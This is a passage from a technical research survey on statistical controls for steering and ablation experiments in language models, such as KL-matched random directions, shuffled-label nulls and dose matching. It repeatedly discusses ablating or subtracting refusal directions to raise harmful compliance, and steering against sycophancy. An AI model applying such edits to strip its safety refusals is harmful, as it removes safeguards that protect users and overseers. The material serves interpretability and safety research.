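$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

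Here $p(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ without steering and $p'(y)$ is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. The off-target KL is the average of this divergence over the reference prompts. The researcher then adjusts the coefficient of each random direction until its off-target KL equals that of the steering vector.

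A short derivation, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, set out in full, shows why equal length doesn't guarantee equal KL. Take one prompt, and let $\lambda$ be the final vector that the model converts into probabilities. The model stores a vector $w_y$ for each token and computes

$$\log p(y) = w_y^{\top}\lambda - A(\lambda), \qquad A(\lambda) = \log\sum_y e^{w_y^{\top}\lambda}$$

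where $A$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If steering changes $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \Delta$, putting this into the definition of KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = A(\lambda+\Delta) - A(\lambda) - \bar{w}^{\top}\Delta$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the token vectors, weighted by $p$. The slope of $A$ at $\lambda$ is also $\bar{w}$. So when we expand $A(\lambda+\Delta)$ around $\lambda$, the first-order term cancels and the leading term is quadratic:

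$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

The matrix $H$ is the second derivative of $A$, which equals the covariance of the token vectors under $p$. The last step is to trace $\Delta$ back to the layer where the researcher steers. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\lambda$ with respect to the activation at that layer, then adding $c\,v$ there changes $\lambda$ by about $c\,Jv$, so

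$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^{\top}F\,v, \qquad F = J^{\top}HJ$$

The local Fisher information $F$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small push in each direction. We average $F$ over a set of reference prompts.

A steering vector and its norm-matched random control might both have length 1, with $v^{\top}Fv$ equal to 0.4 for the steering vector and 0.1 for the control. With a coefficient of 1, the steering vector has a KL of 0.2 and the control has a KL of 0.05, so the control disturbs the predictions only a quarter as much. Doubling the control's coefficient brings its KL up to 0.2, since $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^2\cdot 0.1 = 0.2$.

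In real models the sensitivities can differ far more than this. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used effective rank to measure how many directions account for most of the sensitivity. The effective rank would equal the number of dimensions if every direction mattered equally. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the median ran from 18 at an early layer to 131 at a late one. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, the median was between 3 and 6, but this estimate included only the 50 most sensitive directions and left out any contribution from the rest.

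If 5 of 4,096 directions carried all of the sensitivity in equal shares, a steering vector lying within those five would have a $v^{\top}Fv$ about 820 times that of a typical random vector, and the random vector would need about 29 times the length to match its KL. The real gap should be smaller, because steering vectors don't lie wholly within the most sensitive directions, and because those directions differ between prompts, so averaging over prompts spreads the sensitivity out. But if a steering vector points along directions that the model's output depends on, for whatever reason, norm-matched random vectors are likely to be too weak a control.

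### What a KL match depends on

The formula holds only for small interventions, because the derivation drops every term beyond the quadratic one. *FishBack* also derives a radius within which the dropped terms are guaranteed to stay small. In the paper's tests on a small synthetic model, the typical steering step was between 82 and 1,183 times longer than that radius. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, so the formula may stay accurate far outside the radius, but a coefficient computed from $F$ may not produce the intended KL. The safe procedure is to measure the KL at the strength the study will use and search for the coefficient that matches.

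The match also depends on the reference prompts. A random direction might disturb predictions of computer code but not of small talk, so a coefficient that matches on one set of prompts may be too high or too low on another. Researchers should choose the set before looking at any refusal results and use it for every direction.

They also need to decide how many tokens to measure KL over. Raj measured it at a single position, where the model was about to answer a two-choice question. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, measured it over 16 tokens and accepted a coefficient if the KL fell between 0.09 and 0.11. Measuring at a single position misses damage that builds up over a reply. When Raj had the models write freely and subtracted the refusal vector from Llama 3.1, its replies to 7 of 24 prompts still had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

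If KL is matched on the harmful prompts themselves, the matched KL includes the change in refusals. If a vector lowers the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.01, that change alone contributes a KL of at least 4.5, about 45 times the level in the *STEERCHECK* audit. Random directions would have to change the model's answers just as much to count as matched, which comes close to requiring the effect that the control is meant to test for.

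Off-target matching has the opposite weakness. A vector that acts strongly on harmful prompts and barely on anything else will have a low off-target KL, so its matched random directions will be weak and easy to beat. Beating them shows that the vector changes refusals with less effect on unrelated behavior than random directions have, but not that refusals would persist under an equally large perturbation from another source. A study of refusals should therefore run random directions at equal length as well as at equal KL, and report how the coefficients compare.

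### How much the stricter match changes

Raj compared each of 109 steering settings, which were combinations of model, behavior, sign and strength, with 20 random directions of equal length and another 20 with equal off-target KL. To match KL, he used 48 prompts, eight from each of the other six behaviors, and accepted a coefficient if the KL came within 10% of the target. The score was the probability the model gave to the answer matching the behavior.

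On average, the steering vectors moved this probability by 0.124 in the intended direction, and both kinds of random direction moved it by almost nothing. Random directions raise the probability about as often as they lower it, so the spread of their effects is a better measure of their strength than the average. Across the four models, the steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the norm-matched directions in 105 of 109 settings, but exceeded the same percentile of the KL-matched directions in only 92. The most likely reason is that many random directions had to be made longer to reach the target KL and then had larger effects, both up and down.

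So the stricter control removed an apparent success in about one in eight settings, but the general finding still held. The counts are approximate because the 97.5th percentile of 20 draws lies close to the largest draw, and Raj treats the comparison as descriptive. He also reports the results by model, not by behavior, so they don't show how the refusal vectors performed.

The search matched more than 99% of the random directions in three of the models but only 82% in Mistral, where about 108 of 600 attempts failed. A study with many failures should report what happened to those directions. If they failed because they were too weak to reach the target KL or too erratic to settle near it, the remaining directions are no longer a random sample.

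### Matching an ablation

Ablation has no coefficient to adjust, so the dose depends on how much of the activation lies along the chosen direction. For a random direction, that is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the activation's length (see the previous section).

Ablating a refusal direction can change an activation far more than ablating a random direction. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, measured the cosine between the refusal direction and the last-layer activations of Llama-3.2-3B. The absolute value of this cosine is the share of the activation's length that ablation removes. The cosine averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones, while a random direction in that model's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value. Ablating the refusal direction therefore turns an activation by roughly 17 degrees, compared with about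 1 degree for a random direction.

Ablation also changes the activations on harmless prompts. Their cosine with the direction is negative, so setting the component to zero in both groups moves them nearly as far as the harmful activations, but in the opposite direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that removing a whole component may leave the activation somewhere that has no meaning for the model, and reports that one model then produced nonsense. A random ablation moves the activation so little that it hardly tests for this kind of damage.

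The number of replies that a random ablation changes is a poor measure of its dose. A very slight change to the model's activations can switch its choice between two nearly equally likely words, and one changed word early in a reply can alter everything after it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a fitted direction cut a behavior that the paper calls derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 replies in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other half. Ablating a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although 42 and 44 of the 50 replies differed from the originals. Researchers sometimes cite changed text as evidence that a random ablation was a real intervention, but it only rules out a control that did nothing.

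Even a small removal can change a model's behavior. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether models can distinguish their own replies from replies that someone else had started. Ablating the refusal direction mostly erased this ability, and in four of five models it did so more thoroughly than ablating any of ten random directions. In Qwen3-14B, however, random ablation had a comparable effect. It raised the rate at which the model claimed the tampered replies as its own from 42.1% to 87.6%, compared with 73.6% for the refusal direction. The $1/\sqrt{d}$ argument limits how much length an ablation removes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior will stay the same.

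A better control matches the amount removed, and there are several ways to do this. One is to measure how much the real ablation takes from each token and subtract a random vector of that length:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,u$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction and $u$ is a random direction, both of length one. This copies the dose token by token. Its drawback is that it writes something new into the activation, which a true ablation doesn't do.

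Another way is to ablate many random directions at once. Ablating $k$ mutually orthogonal random directions in $d$ dimensions removes a component about $\sqrt{k/d}$ times as long as the activation. To match a share of 0.3 in 3,072 dimensions, we need $k = 0.3^2 \times 3072 \approx 276$. Like the refusal ablation, this control removes part of the activation, but it slightly weakens many features, whereas the refusal ablation deletes one direction completely.

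*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies the same idea to sparse autoencoder features. It ablates randomly chosen features, adding more until the length of their total contribution matches that of the features under study, within a set tolerance.

A study can also ablate directions for unrelated concepts as controls. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used sentiment and formality directions alongside a random one, at six layers in each of five models. Concept directions come from the model's own activations, so ablating one probably removes more of the activation than ablating a random direction. The amount will vary, so a study should report the share removed for each direction.

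### A result that reversed when the layers matched

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, a July 2026 study by the same three researchers as *STEERCHECK*, shows how much depends on matching the doses. It examines the popular claim that ablating a selected set of sparse autoencoder features changes behavior more efficiently, for a given disturbance, than steering with a single ordinary vector ("dense steering").

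Their main tests used Gemma-2-9B and an autoencoder with about 16,000 features at layer 20. The dense vector was the average activation on prompts that the model refused minus the average on harmful prompts that it answered. They ranked the autoencoder's features by their cosine with this vector and ablated the top 400, 800 or 1,600, so both methods had the same target. Each of six data splits had 160 held-out prompts that the model normally refused, for 960 tests in all. A reply counted as harmful compliance only if a judge model marked it unsafe and it passed an automatic coherence check.

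When the group tuned both methods to produce the same amount of harmful compliance, the methods tied, as expected. The group then held fixed the disturbance, measured as the change in a token's activation relative to the activation's norm, and compared the resulting compliance against three versions of dense steering. The first spread the vector over all layers, as is common. The second applied it only at layer 20. The third also applied it only at layer 20, but used only the part of the vector that the ablated features could express.

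| Change per token | Sparse minus dense at all layers | Sparse minus dense at layer 20 | Sparse minus dense at layer 20, within the features' span |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +0.094 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| About 0.20 | +0.104 | −0.058 | −0.037 |
| About 0.30 | +0.066 | −0.286 | −0.204 |

The figures are differences in the rate of coherent harmful compliance, and every 95% interval except the one for −0.006 excludes zero. At every level, the sparse features looked more efficient than all-layer steering but were less efficient than steering at the same layer, by up to 0.29. At the highest level, dense steering at layer 20 produced harmful compliance on 50% of the tests, and feature ablation did so on 21%. A second judge gave lower rates in the same order, 38% and 15%.

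The first comparison matched the total change per token but not the layers where it was applied. For a change of about 0.3 per token, the all-layer version used a coefficient of 0.15 at each layer, while the single-layer version could use 0.31 at layer 20. The sparse method had therefore been compared with a vector at about half the strength it could have had at that layer.

Even the fairer comparison equalizes only length and layer. At the highest level, the model scored 12 points lower on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with feature ablation than with same-layer steering, so ablation did more collateral damage and had less of the intended effect. Using the features also did more damage when the group added refusals instead of removing them. At a change of 0.30, amplifying the refusal features cut the model's GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 40%, while adding the dense vector left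 it at about 68%. Amplifying the features reduced harmful compliance further, to 12% compared with 29%, but it did so much general damage that it's hard to call the two doses equal.

The study's random control has the weakness described above for ablations. In Gemma-2-27B, ablating 1,600 randomly chosen features changed each token by 0.020, while ablating the 1,600 features closest to the refusal direction changed it by 0.275. The random set produced harmful compliance on 2% of tests and the chosen set on 75%. Although the sets were the same size, the chosen set's dose was about 14 times larger, so the random set's low compliance rate is weak evidence that the choice of features mattered.

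The group also reports large advantages for sparse features in two other models, but in those models it compared sparse features only with all-layer steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sparse method led by 0.30 to 0.38. In Gemma-2-27B, it reached 75% compliance at a change of 0.275. The weakest dense setting the group tried in that model changed each token by 0.603 and reached 43%, so the two methods were not compared at the same dose.

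These gaps are much wider than the one that reversed, so the sparse features may keep some of their lead under a fairer test. But the Llama baseline looks suspiciously weak. Dense steering never exceeded 6% compliance on Llama, even at more than twice the disturbance of the sparse method. The group attributes this to how Llama represents refusal, yet Wang, Miehling and colleagues suppressed refusals in the same model with a single direction, as described in the first section. The difference may come from how each group built its vector or where each applied it. Running the dense vector at layer 15, where the Llama autoencoder operates, would test the second possibility.

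## Shuffled labels and other controls built from the same data

Random directions are a weak control, even at matched steering strength, because they are nearly orthogonal to the steering vector. The comparison shows only that the steering vector has a larger effect than nearly unrelated directions. A vector that pointed only partly toward the relevant concept would usually pass the same test.

Random directions also do not depend on how the model's activations are distributed. Activations vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, a random direction has on average 0.16% of its squared length in the space spanned by the eight directions where activations vary most. A steering vector built from activations can lie almost entirely in that space.

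Researchers can build stricter controls from the activations that produced the steering vector, either by drawing random directions from the part of the space where those activations vary or by repeating the whole construction with shuffled labels.

### Directions in which activations vary

Take $N$ activations at the steered layer, with average $\bar{x}$, and compute their covariance:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^{\top}$$

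The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, ranked by how much the activations vary along each one. If the matrix $U_k$ holds the top $k$ of them as columns, a random direction within their span is

$$v_{\text{PCA}} = \frac{U_k a}{\lVert U_k a\rVert}, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_k)$$

A related control draws a vector from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $C$, which favors high-variance directions without excluding the rest. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed the difference between two such draws as a better baseline than isotropic noise, which favors no direction. It also advised against pushing the current activation toward a randomly drawn one, because this also subtracts part of the current activation.

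If a steering vector outperforms these controls, its effect is not just what any high-variance direction would produce. But the model's output isn't necessarily sensitive to high-variance directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared the top 15 principal components with the 15 directions of highest curvature, a measure of sensitivity to small moves, and found that the two sets overlapped about as little as random sets would. A study that uses principal components should therefore still match the dose by its effect on the output.

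The control may also resemble the steering vector less than isotropic directions do. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained its vectors instead of averaging activations, and the top tenth of the principal components held 1–2% of the vectors' squared length, compared with about 10% for an isotropic direction. A study should report this share for its own vector.

### Shuffled labels

A shuffled-label direction comes from the same examples and the same procedure as the steering vector, but with random labels. Suppose the data consist of $n$ pairs, such as the same question with a refusing answer and with a complying answer. Let $d_i$ be the activation for the positive member of pair $i$ minus the activation for the negative member. The steering vector is the average $\bar{d}$, and the shuffled version flips a coin for each pair:

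$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i d_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ with equal probability}$$

The harmful and harmless instructions behind the usual refusal direction don't come in pairs. There the researcher pools all $2n$ activations, puts them in a random order $\pi$, and treats the first half as harmful:

$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_{\pi(j)} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=n+1}^{2n}x_{\pi(j)}$$

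The researcher then rescales either vector to match the real vector's dose, ranks the real effect among the shuffled effects, and computes a p-value with the formula from the section on random directions.

This ranking is valid if the labels are exchangeable under the hypothesis being tested. For pairs, this means that if the label made no difference, $(\varepsilon_1 d_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n d_n)$ would have the same joint distribution as $(d_1, \dots, d_n)$ for every choice of signs. The real labeling would then be one of $2^n$ equally likely labelings. For unpaired data, it would be one of $\binom{2n}{n}$ equally likely splits, as in the example of $n$ cases and $n$ controls in *Exact testing with random permutations*. With 128 pairs, or 128 prompts in each group, there are more than $10^{38}$ possible labelings.

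Exchangeability can fail when examples depend on one another. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes a common mistake of this kind, in which researchers independently flip the signs of differences that share training data. A steering dataset has the same problem if its 128 pairs are 16 questions in eight wordings each. Flipping the signs for all eight wordings of a question together fixes this. According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, the number of possible sign patterns then depends on the number of blocks, which here are the questions, so it falls from $2^{128}$ to $2^{16}$, or 65,536, which is still plenty.

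### An audit with three families of controls

*STEERCHECK* (Luo and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of these controls, with every direction matched by its KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Its main audit concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, rather than refusal. Luo and colleagues built a vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and tested it on 128 items, each with two possible answers. The score was the model's logit for the answer that resists the user minus its logit for the other answer.

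Adding the vector raised the average score by 4.23. The group then ran 320 directions from each family.

| | Isotropic | Top eight principal components | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the effects | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Directions with an effect of at least 4.23 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrected p-value | .0093 | .0093 | .0156 |
| Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector | .014 | .338 | .577 |
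| Share with a cosine of at least .5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

The group had set a threshold of .01 in advance, so the vector passed against the isotropic directions and the principal components but failed against the shuffled labels. The p-values include the Holm correction for multiple tests, which here multiplies the smallest of the three by 3, so the lowest corrected value possible with 320 draws is .0093. An initial run with 100 draws could not have reached .01. The vector failed narrowly against the shuffled labels. It would have passed if two shuffled directions had been above 4.23 instead of four, or if the threshold had been the usual .05.

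Random isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so any part of the effect that reverses with the direction cancels out in this average. The remaining 1.12 therefore comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

The principal-component family also overlapped substantially with the real vector. For a fixed vector in an eight-dimensional space, the cosine with a random direction in that space has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8} \approx .354$. The measured value was .338, so about 95% of the real vector's length must lie within the top eight components. This is probably because contrasting answers are a major source of variation in such data, in which case the principal components contain the contrast that the control is supposed to leave out.

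The group also required the vector to work reliably across items. They tested this by comparing the seventh-smallest of its 128 individual effects, −1.50, with the same statistic for the controls. The vector failed against all three control families, so the overall verdict was negative. They caution that this failure is weak evidence against the vector, because they don't know how often this part of the test would detect a vector that works.

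### Alignment leakage

The failure against shuffled labels is weak evidence that the labels hardly matter, because the four shuffled directions that exceeded the real effect were close copies of the real vector (cosines of .93, .87, .86 and .80). Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

Suppose there are 128 pairs, and each difference $d_i$ has a component of 3 along a shared direction and a component of 4 along a direction specific to that pair. In the real average, the shared component is still 3, while the pair-specific components mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of length $4/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.35$.

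Flipping the signs at random often produces a split as uneven as 70 pluses and 58 minuses, which reduces the common component to $3 \times 12/128 \approx 0.28$. The peculiar components still contribute 0.35. The shuffled vector is only about 0.45 long, but its cosine with the common direction is $0.28/0.45 \approx 0.62$. When the researcher scales it up to match the dose of the real vector, the leftover common component grows by the same factor.

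The general derivation follows the same steps. Let $u$ be the real vector scaled to length one, and let $p_i = d_i^{\top}u$ be the part of each pair difference that lies along it. The signs are independent and average zero, so the component of the shuffled vector along $u$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i p_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i^2$$

The cross terms also vanish from the expected squared length of the whole vector:

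$$E\,\lVert v_{\text{shuf}}\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2$$

Dividing the first by the second and taking the square root gives the approximate spread of the cosine:

$$\mathrm{SD}(\cos) \approx A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}}$$

The number of pairs cancels out. Adding pairs shrinks the leftover signal and the leftover noise at the same rate, so the stretched vector is just as aligned as before. In the invented example, $A = 3/5 = .6$ whether there are 128 pairs or 12,800. In the Qwen audit, $A$ was .606, close to the measured spread of .577. The approximation is less accurate when some pair differences are much longer than others.

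*Robust multi-group gene set analysis with few replicates* describes a related problem in genetics, where some permutations nearly reproduce the correct labels and let the true signal leak into the null distribution. With 128 pairs, a random labeling almost never comes close to the correct one, so leakage in steering comes mainly from rescaling, which turns a slight imbalance of signs into a strong direction.

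$A$ is large when the pair differences agree with one another. This agreement also makes a steering vector work well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the average cosine between individual differences and the final vector predicted how reliably steering succeeded. The datasets with the most consistent differences therefore produce the shuffled controls that are hardest to distinguish from the real vector. If every pair difference were identical, each shuffled vector would be an exact copy of the real one or of its opposite, except in the rare draw where the signs cancel completely.

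### How much alignment is enough

Leakage would matter less if a direction had to match the real vector closely to have much effect. In the audit, partial alignment was enough. Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 control directions and grouped them by their cosine with the real vector:

| Average cosine | −.88 | −.49 | −.12 | .00 | .12 | .30 | .49 | .69 | .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
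| Effect, as % of the real vector's | −80 | −17 | 26 | 29 | 54 | 73 | 85 | 91 | 97 |

A direction with a cosine of only .30 had nearly three-quarters of the effect. Among the shuffled directions alone, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was .94. The pooled figures mix three families that also differ in other ways, and the group measured the cosines only after reaching its conclusion. The figures also cover only one behavior at one layer of one model, and the group says its most important open question is whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

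The p-value remains valid despite leakage, but the test loses power. If the labels were exchangeable, the real vector would be one draw from the shuffled distribution, equally likely to land at any rank however similar the draws were. When the labels do matter, many shuffled directions carry part of the real vector's signal, which makes them harder to outperform.

The group tested how closely a direction must align with the gradient of the score to pass these controls. The gradient is the direction that raises the score fastest for a small push, and the group built planted directions with a known cosine to it. With 100 draws per family, a planted direction needed a cosine of .20 to reliably exceed the 95th percentile of all three families. The real vector's cosine was only .154. A cosine between .05 and .07 was enough against isotropic directions alone, even at the stricter .01 threshold.

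The group computed leakage for three datasets at seven layers each to see whether it was peculiar to one layer, simulating 4,000 shuffled vectors in each case. Two of the datasets concerned sycophancy, and the third, on benign compliance in Qwen3-14B, is the closest to refusal. Its $A$ ranged from .78 to .97, and between 32% and 46% of its shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least .5 with the real one. Because a shuffled vector and its opposite are equally likely, about as many had a cosine of −.5 or below. At the worst layer, roughly nine in ten shuffled vectors therefore had a cosine of at least .5 in absolute value.

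These simulations involved no steering, so they don't show how the shuffled vectors would affect the model's answers. The main audit didn't include benign compliance, which had failed an earlier screen for an effect that changes steadily in one direction. All three datasets come from two related series of Qwen models.

The argument also applies to unpaired harmful and harmless prompts. $A$ is then the square root of the fraction of the pooled activations' variance that lies along the refusal direction, and the number of prompts again cancels.

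The cosines that Dang and Ngo measured in Llama-3.2-3B, described in the previous section, give a rough lower bound on the spread of the shuffled cosines. Harmful prompts averaged .32 along the refusal direction and harmless ones −.28, so each group's average lies about .30 of an activation's length from the midpoint. If the activations have similar lengths, this gap alone puts at least 9% of the variance along the refusal direction. The shuffled cosines would then have a standard deviation of at least .30, compared with .018 for isotropic directions in the same model.

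### When shuffled labels reproduce the effect

If a shuffled direction works nearly as well as the real one, the examples and procedure may produce the effect without the labels, or the shuffled direction may have kept much of the real one.

This ambiguity matters for a result in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), which tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint that influenced the answer. Each question came with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction for which option the hint named, erased it from the residual stream at the end of the question, and measured the model's next-token probabilities just before its explanation. He scored the effect on those probabilities from 0, for no change, to 1, for the change caused by naming a different option in the hint.

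Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B produced a tiny change of .0028, but in all three random seeds this was larger than the change from a random direction matched to the covariance of the activations. A direction fitted the same way but with scrambled hint labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The study required this control to reproduce clearly less than half, so the real direction failed. The scrambled and real directions removed similar amounts from the activations, so a difference in dose cannot explain the result. Eftekharizadeh points out that the covariance-matched control alone would not have revealed this failure.

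Under the rule, he is right to conclude that the effect isn't specific to the hint, but leakage may still account for some of it. Ablation makes leakage easier to mistake for a real null effect, because removing a direction and removing its opposite are the same operation. If two shuffled vectors have cosines of .8 and −.8 with the real direction, the effects of adding them tend to cancel in the average, but ablating either one removes much of the real direction, so the effects of ablation accumulate.

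Plotting effect against cosine helps to distinguish the explanations. If shuffled directions with cosines near zero still produce most of the effect, the labels are probably not responsible. If only the aligned directions do, the control mostly tested copies of the real vector. In the sycophancy audit, directions with cosines near zero produced 29% of the effect and those near .9 produced 97%, which suggests that leakage is the main reason the shuffled family had such a large effect. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the distribution of cosines with any shuffled control. Both can be computed from the stored activations without rerunning the model.

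Balancing the signs can also reduce leakage at the source. If exactly half the pairs are flipped, the common component in the invented example cancels and only the variation between pairs remains. The group used a version of this in a later study on 512 test items, with eight pluses and eight minuses in every block of 16 pairs and 999 draws per family. A vector for continuing English text in French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which shows that the full test can be passed. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

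The real labeling has only pluses, so a balanced shuffle could never produce it. The argument that the real labeling is equally likely to land at any rank therefore no longer holds exactly. None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from exchangeability.

### Negation, new data and mirrored prompts

Luo and colleagues ran further tests that don't depend on a null family. In one, adding the sycophancy vector raised the score by 4.23, and subtracting it at the same KL lowered the score by 3.90. The effect therefore depends on the vector's sign and is not a general result of disturbing the model.

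The result held up less well on new data. The group took 512 items from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to build vectors and 1,024 to test them, using one selected layer in each of three models. In Qwen3-14B, the vector raised the score by 0.37 and its negation lowered it by 0.90. Going by the reported p-value, 57 of 320 shuffled directions did at least as well as the real one. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the vector failed both of the group's tests, and in Gemma-3-27B it moved the score slightly the wrong way. Accuracy, the share of items on which the model preferred the right answer, did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

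The mirrored test is the most informative about what the vectors represent. For each of 64 facts, the group wrote one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. A vector that helps the model stand by the facts should raise the score when the user is wrong without lowering it when the user is right. The group tested Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods each. The vectors raised the score for wrong users in all four combinations, but lowered it for correct users in three of them. We would expect this if the vectors mostly make the model contradict people.

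Steering showed little practical benefit even in the one combination that passed, Qwen scored on complete answers. The score improved, but when the user was wrong, Qwen preferred the right answer for 50 of the 64 facts after steering, compared with 51 before. When people rated freely written replies, the rate of correct statements to wrong users rose by 17 percentage points for DeepSeek and by a negligible 2 for Qwen.

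One reason for the contradiction may be that, in the construction data, the answer that counted as positive always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". A vector that represented only this difference could outperform both random and shuffled directions, just as a vector for the style of misuse requests could. A refusal dataset has the same weakness if every refusing answer begins with "I cannot". For refusal, mirrored prompts would pair harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same words, and a vector for harm should not raise refusals equally on both.

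### A broader test with fewer draws

Raj also ran shuffled-label controls at the 109 steering settings described in the previous section, and his results are more favorable to steering vectors. For each model, he built the refusal vector from 275 pairs in which one answer declines a request and the other complies. For each behavior and direction, he considered only strengths that kept the loss on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, chose the one with the largest effect, and tested it on new items.

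The shuffled vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by .001 on average, compared with .124 for the real ones. As with random directions, the average is a poor measure of how strong the individual vectors were. A shuffled vector and its opposite are equally likely, so strong effects in opposite directions tend to cancel. The .123 gap between the averages would be just as large if half the shuffled vectors were near copies of the real one and the other half were near its opposite.

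The real vectors' effects exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled effects in 79 of the 109 settings (72.5%). They exceeded the same percentile for random directions of equal length in 105 settings and for random directions of equal KL in 92. The shuffled vectors were therefore the hardest controls to beat, even though they were matched only on length and lacked the stricter match on KL. The difference was especially large in Llama 3.1, where the real vector exceeded the percentile in 29 of 32 settings against random directions of equal length but in only 17 against shuffled vectors.

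With 20 shuffled draws per setting, leakage alone could produce many of these failures. If the cosines were distributed as in the sycophancy audit, about five of every 20 shuffled vectors would have a cosine of at least .5. There would be about a 62% chance that at least one exceeded .9, and a single near copy like that could decide the outcome.

None of these figures is specific to refusal, and all of them come from choices between two given answers. When the models wrote freely, a judge model rated how strongly each reply refused on a scale from 0 to 4. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the average from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the average slightly, to 2.51. No human checked the judge's ratings, and there were only 24 prompts. Still, a vector that passes these controls on two-choice questions may not increase refusals in ordinary replies.

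### Shuffled controls in refusal studies

Shuffled labels are rare in work on refusals, and the available studies use very few shuffles. Suresh and colleagues, in their work on unanswerable image questions, ran a single shuffled direction in each model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, also used one. The refusals in that study are "I don't know" replies to factual questions, and may have a different basis from refusals of harmful requests.

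Kazei fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to separate activations before refusals from activations before wrong answers, then steered Qwen3-1.7B along the probe's direction. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, steering at 0.9 times the typical activation length raised the share of replies that opened like a refusal from 10% to 97%. Only 30% of the replies were refusals when judged in full, because many opened with a hedge and then answered. Three random directions and one probe direction fitted to shuffled labels had no such effect at strengths below the typical activation length. At strengths above it, one of the random directions also broke some existing refusals.

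A shuffled direction with no effect is reassuring, but a single draw is hard to interpret without knowing its cosine with the real direction. A shuffled direction with a cosine near zero tests little more than another random direction would. The absence of an effect is much more informative when the cosine is large. The formula for $A$ doesn't settle which case applies, because it describes differences between averages and a probe weights the activations differently.

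The same study suggests that partial alignment can be enough for refusals too. Kazei compared the probe direction with a sparse autoencoder feature and with a direction optimized to produce refusal openings. The three were between 50 and 81 degrees apart (cosines of about .64 to .16), yet each could make nearly all the wrong answers open like refusals. A shuffled refusal direction with a cosine of .3 might therefore work quite well, and researchers who tested only one shuffled direction could wrongly conclude that the labels don't matter.

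## Dose-response curves and reversing the sign

The controls described so far compare a steering vector with other directions at a fixed strength. Researchers can also vary the strength, from strongly negative through zero to strongly positive, and plot refusals against it. This dose-response curve helps separate an effect of the direction from one of disturbing the model.

At a small enough strength, almost any direction has opposite effects when reversed. So even if adding a vector raises refusals and subtracting it lowers them, people shouldn't conclude from these curves alone that the vector represents refusal, as they often do.

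### One strength is weak evidence

In the study of "I don't know" refusals from the previous section, Kazei also tested his three directions for Qwen3-1.7B at a range of strengths, on 201 questions that the model had answered wrongly. The table shows the share of replies whose first token began a refusal. Strengths are multiples of the typical activation length.

| Direction | 0.12× | 0.21× | 0.30× | 0.46× | 0.91× |
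|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22% | 29% | 35% | 45% | 92% |
| Autoencoder feature | 40% | 64% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimized | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 0.91×, the three directions look interchangeable. At 0.21×, the optimized direction is more than three times as effective as the probe direction.

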